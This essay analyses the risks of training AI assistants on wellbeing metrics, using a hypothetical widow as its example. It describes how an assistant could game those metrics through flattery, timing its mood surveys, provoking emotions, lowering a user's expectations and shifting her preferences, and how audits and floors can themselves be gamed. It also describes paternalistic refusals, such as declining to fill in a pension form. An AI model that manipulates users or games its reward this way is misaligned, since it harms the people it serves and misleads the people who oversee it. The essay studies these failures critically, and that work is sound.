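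Today's assistants can't do that to the widow, but there are milder ways to raise her affect balance. Flattery is the easiest, and people in the sycophancy trials liked it. A system that also arranged her medical care could ask her doctor for sedatives whenever she cried. It could also raise her ratings without changing how she feels. Suppose it asks about her mood ten times a day, and she would answer −6 the two times she is crying and 2 the other eight times. Her average would be 0.4. If the system learns not to ask while she is crying, her average rises to 2 although her day is no better. A company that averages over its current users can also improve its score by driving unhappy users away.

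An AI that maximised emodiversity would try to produce whichever emotions a person felt least. For the widow's contented neighbour, these might be fear and disgust, so the AI could fill the neighbour's news feed with stories about burglaries and food poisoning. Since the index ignores how much people feel overall, the AI could also get a perfect score by dulling the neighbour's emotions until she felt each one equally rarely.

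Life satisfaction depends on what people expect as well as what they have. Someone can come to agree that "in most ways my life is close to my ideal" because her life has improved or because she has given up on her ideal. Getting her to give up is often easier. An assistant might tell the widow that most people her age are lonely and that she shouldn't hope for much company. Developers can't simply forbid such advice, because lowering an expectation is sometimes wise, as it may be for the man who has failed the medical school entrance exam four times. If he gives up, his satisfaction score can't show whether his plan was hopeless or would have worked next year.

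Eudaimonic targets invite moralising and paternalism. The assistant might suggest volunteering whenever the widow wanted to watch television. It might refuse to fill in her pension form because doing it herself would build competence. Since eudaimonic questionnaires mostly measure whether people feel that their lives have purpose, it could also raise her score by persuading her that her nightly conversations with it were important work.

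Emotional capability is a harder target to overdo, because people only need to stay above a threshold. But an AI would find it hard to check whether they do. If it had to confirm that someone could still feel fear, it would have a reason to frighten them.

### Three assistants for the widow

An invented example shows how affect balance and emodiversity can both go wrong as targets. Suppose the widow could spend the next month with one of three assistants, and we knew how she would rate, at the end of the month, how often she had felt four emotions, from 0 ("never") to 4 ("most of the time"). The last column uses the entropy formula for emodiversity.

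| What the assistant does | Joy | Contentment | Sadness | Anxiety | Affect balance | Emodiversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracts and flatters her | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.19 |
| Provokes every feeling | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Keeps her company patiently and helps her see friends | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.31 |

Most people would choose patient company for a friend whose husband had died two months earlier. An AI that maximised affect balance would flatter the friend instead, and one that maximised emodiversity would provoke every feeling in them.

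Combining the two indices doesn't help. Suppose a developer scores each assistant by

Score = affect balance + w × emodiversity

No single weight w makes patient company beat both alternatives. It beats flattery only if w is more than about 21, and it beats provoking every feeling only if w is less than about 7. Patient company is better because the widow is sad about her husband and is spending time with people who knew him, but the ratings record neither fact.

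### When an AI changes what people want

Building an AI to aim at whatever the widow wants, instead of at either index, wouldn't solve the problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that people's preferences change and that an AI can change them.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified if she had known this at the start.

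Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's preferences should count. One judges each moment by what the person wants at that moment. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 the first time, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he gives each one 100. Over three steps the AI gets −100 + 100 + 100, or 100 in total, so it does best by converting him.

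Judging everything by what Bob wants at the end is worse, because his original objection no longer counts at all. Judging by what he wants at the start would protect him, but it can also trap people. If he were a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Likewise, an assistant that served only the wishes the widow had in the month of the funeral might discourage her from moving house three years later.

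Under the most cautious option, the AI acts only if every version of the person, before or after any influence, would consider the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Claiming the widow's pension would pass this test. Encouraging her to meet someone new might not, because the idea might appal her now even if she would be glad of it in two years. Carroll and colleagues find that this rule often permits no action at all. All eight options either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical.

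They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help their friends acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. That is true, but a friend influences only a few people, who can usually see what she is doing. An assistant that nudged a billion people towards wishes that are easier to satisfy could change what a whole society thinks is worth wanting.

### Can anyone optimise another person's flourishing?

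Some people object to optimising flourishing from outside at all. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* draws on John Stuart Mill, who compared human nature to a tree that has to grow by its own inner forces, not a machine built to a plan, and on Aristotle, who thought that people become virtuous by practising virtue. On this view, making choices is part of flourishing, so if an AI made all the right choices for the widow, she might have a pleasant life but wouldn't be flourishing.

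The essay also considers a reply associated with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He proposes that an AI should aim to realise human values, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such an AI could discover that people value making their own choices, and leave those choices to them. Cosmos Institute responds that behaviour shows who people have been but not who they are trying to become. If earlier systems have already shaped that behaviour, the AI will also learn desires that people never endorsed.

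This is a good argument against an AI that decides for people, but a much weaker one against an AI that helps them. A physiotherapist can't walk for her patient, but she can make him far more likely to walk. The argument also has little force when the good is relief from severe pain, which morphine provides without any effort from the patient.

A developer might try to answer the objection by adding autonomy to the target, perhaps by counting how many decisions the widow makes for herself. An AI that maximised this number would keep asking her to make trivial choices, such as which brand of teabags to order.

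### Several measures with floors

If every single measure has a bad extreme, developers could use several and refuse to let any of them fall too far. Ruan and colleagues propose a version of this called Return on Flourishing (RoF):

RoF = change in flourishing / resources invested

Flourishing here covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Because a big gain in one area could hide a serious loss in another, Ruan and colleagues would normally approve or expand the use of an AI system only if it met five conditions:

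- Overall flourishing rises compared with what would have happened without the system.
- No important area of flourishing falls below a threshold agreed beforehand.
- No group of people who are substantially affected suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

They imagine a company that uses AI to change about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15%, errors fall by 12% and the company makes money, but workers have less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. This would be a success by ordinary business standards. Under RoF, the company would have to redesign the jobs and test them again. The assistant that flattered the widow would probably fail under the same rules if she stopped seeing her friends.

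Floors also help when a target leaves nothing out but makes the wrong trade-offs. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study AIs that care about everything people care about but trade these things off differently. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Cross and colleagues prove that such trade-offs exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. A minimum level of satisfaction would rule out this extreme whatever the trade-off.

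But an AI can meet a floor without achieving the floor's purpose. Suppose the widow's developer maximises affect balance and requires emodiversity of at least 1.3. Among the three assistants in the table, this rule picks patient company. However, the flattering assistant could add some alarming headlines and a sad film, changing her ratings to 4, 4, 2 and 2. Her affect balance would then be 2 and her emodiversity 1.33, which meets the requirement and beats patient company on both measures. A floor on the time she spends with friends would be better, though an AI optimising something else would tend to give her only that minimum.

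RoF also has weaknesses. Because it is a ratio, it favours cheap improvements over large ones. An app that adds 1 point of flourishing for £10 has twice the return of a bereavement group that adds 10 points for £200, even though the group helps a widow far more. Somebody also has to set the thresholds, and Ruan and colleagues want the people affected to help set them rather than leave the decision to the company alone. They accept that nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a trial.

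They also warn against treating RoF as a single number for an AI to maximise, but elsewhere they propose putting flourishing into AI systems' objectives and giving it more weight as AI advances. The warning seems wiser, because five conditions that a committee checks before a launch are much harder to exploit than a formula that an AI optimises every day.

### Stopping at good enough

Another remedy is to optimise less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies AIs that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes. In their model, an AI that acts at random is fairly safe, because it takes skill to cause a catastrophe. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to an electricity grid's software would struggle to get any accepted. A sufficiently capable agent, however, tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers can give it an impractically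 large amount of information about what they want. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

One way to limit optimisation is a design called a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and Cross and colleagues recommend. It picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the options instead of taking the one with the highest score. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 equally ordinary plans for cheering the widow up, and the highest-scoring plan is to send her fake letters from old friends. An AI that maximised the score would send the letters, while a quantilizer picking from the best 100 plans would have a 1% chance of sending them. But if it chose separately for each of a billion users, about ten million would get fake letters. It also wouldn't help if most of the best 100 plans involved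 flattery.

A developer could instead set a level that counts as good enough, such as an affect balance of 0.5. The AI can reach this level by patiently keeping someone company or by flattering them, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer either.

The main difficulty is knowing when to stop. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Neth considers letting an AI run until things get worse and then switching it off. That requires less knowledge, but the harm may appear late or have another cause. The widow's friends might not stop calling until months after she began turning down their invitations. If her mood falls in June, the cause could be the assistant or her husband's birthday.

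### Looking further ahead

An AI has less reason to flatter or distract people when its target includes effects a year away. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more attention today but later makes people trust a website's recommendations less. A system optimised only for the next click will always choose clickbait, while one optimised over a longer period can learn to avoid it.

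But a longer horizon also gives an AI time to benefit from changing people. Converting Bob brings no net gain over one or two steps, but the gain grows with every step after that. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, an AI that looks far enough ahead will always have a reason to change a person's preferences if the new ones are easier to satisfy on average. Shortening the horizon removes some bad incentives and creates others, so no length is safe in general.

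Long horizons are also difficult in practice because, as van der Maden and colleagues warn, it is hard to tell which part of a system caused a change in someone's wellbeing. If the widow is happier after a year, the cause may be the assistant, a new neighbour or the passage of time. In his dissertation, *Designing Positive AI*, van der Maden (2024) says that designers should balance what people want now against their long-term wellbeing without building an "AI nanny". That is the right aim, but an assistant that optimises only for the widow's wellbeing next year always has a reason to overrule what she wants tonight.

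### Auditing instead of rewarding

Developers could also keep wellbeing out of the training reward and use it only to check the results. They might train an assistant to be honest and helpful, then run a six-month trial to see whether its users were lonelier or more anxious than people without it. The assistant would not have been trained to raise wellbeing scores, so the scores would be more trustworthy. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* similarly argues that some measures of whether an AI is aligned are better kept out of training, so that developers can still use them to check the AI.

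Ruan and colleagues also suggest using their measures to monitor AI systems after release. A steady rise in users' loneliness could show that an AI was meeting a narrow goal at their expense, even if it passed every technical test.

An audit can become a target without anyone deciding that it should. If a company builds 50 versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best audit result, it is optimising for that result, though more slowly than training would. It can reduce this risk by using the audit to reject harmful versions without ranking the rest, and by having outsiders choose some of the questions. Audits also find problems late. By the time a six-month trial finds one, millions of people may have been using the assistant for half a year. And an audit can detect only what somebody thought to ask about, so an audit of loneliness and anxiety would miss the loss of guilt.

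### Letting users decide

The last remedy is to let people correct the AI as it works. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the AI can keep making things better if people keep updating its target to include what matters most at the time, and if it doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. The widow might ask for distraction in the first week, help with the pension in the second month, and more time with friends by the summer.

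Neth points out that to choose the right target at each stage, people would have to know how much each thing matters to them at that moment, including things they can't measure. If they knew all that, they would hardly need a simplified target.

People can still improve a measure without knowing everything. At Delft University of Technology, van der Maden ran a wellbeing survey during the pandemic, with 20,311 participants across seven studies. Students and staff helped design it, and the version adapted to the university did better than a standard questionnaire in a comparison with 1,719 participants. The studies took two years, though, which is a long time for a company that changes its assistant every few weeks.

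User control is also worth less if the AI can influence the user. If an assistant has taught the widow to expect little company, she won't complain to it about being alone. Cosmos Institute suggests that an assistant should make its influence visible, show people options they didn't take, and make it realistic to leave for a competitor. These are sensible protections against secret influence, but they help less when someone knows she is being flattered and likes it. If the widow calmly considers her friends' objections and still says she wants to spend her evenings being told how wonderful she is, user control gives the assistant no reason to refuse.
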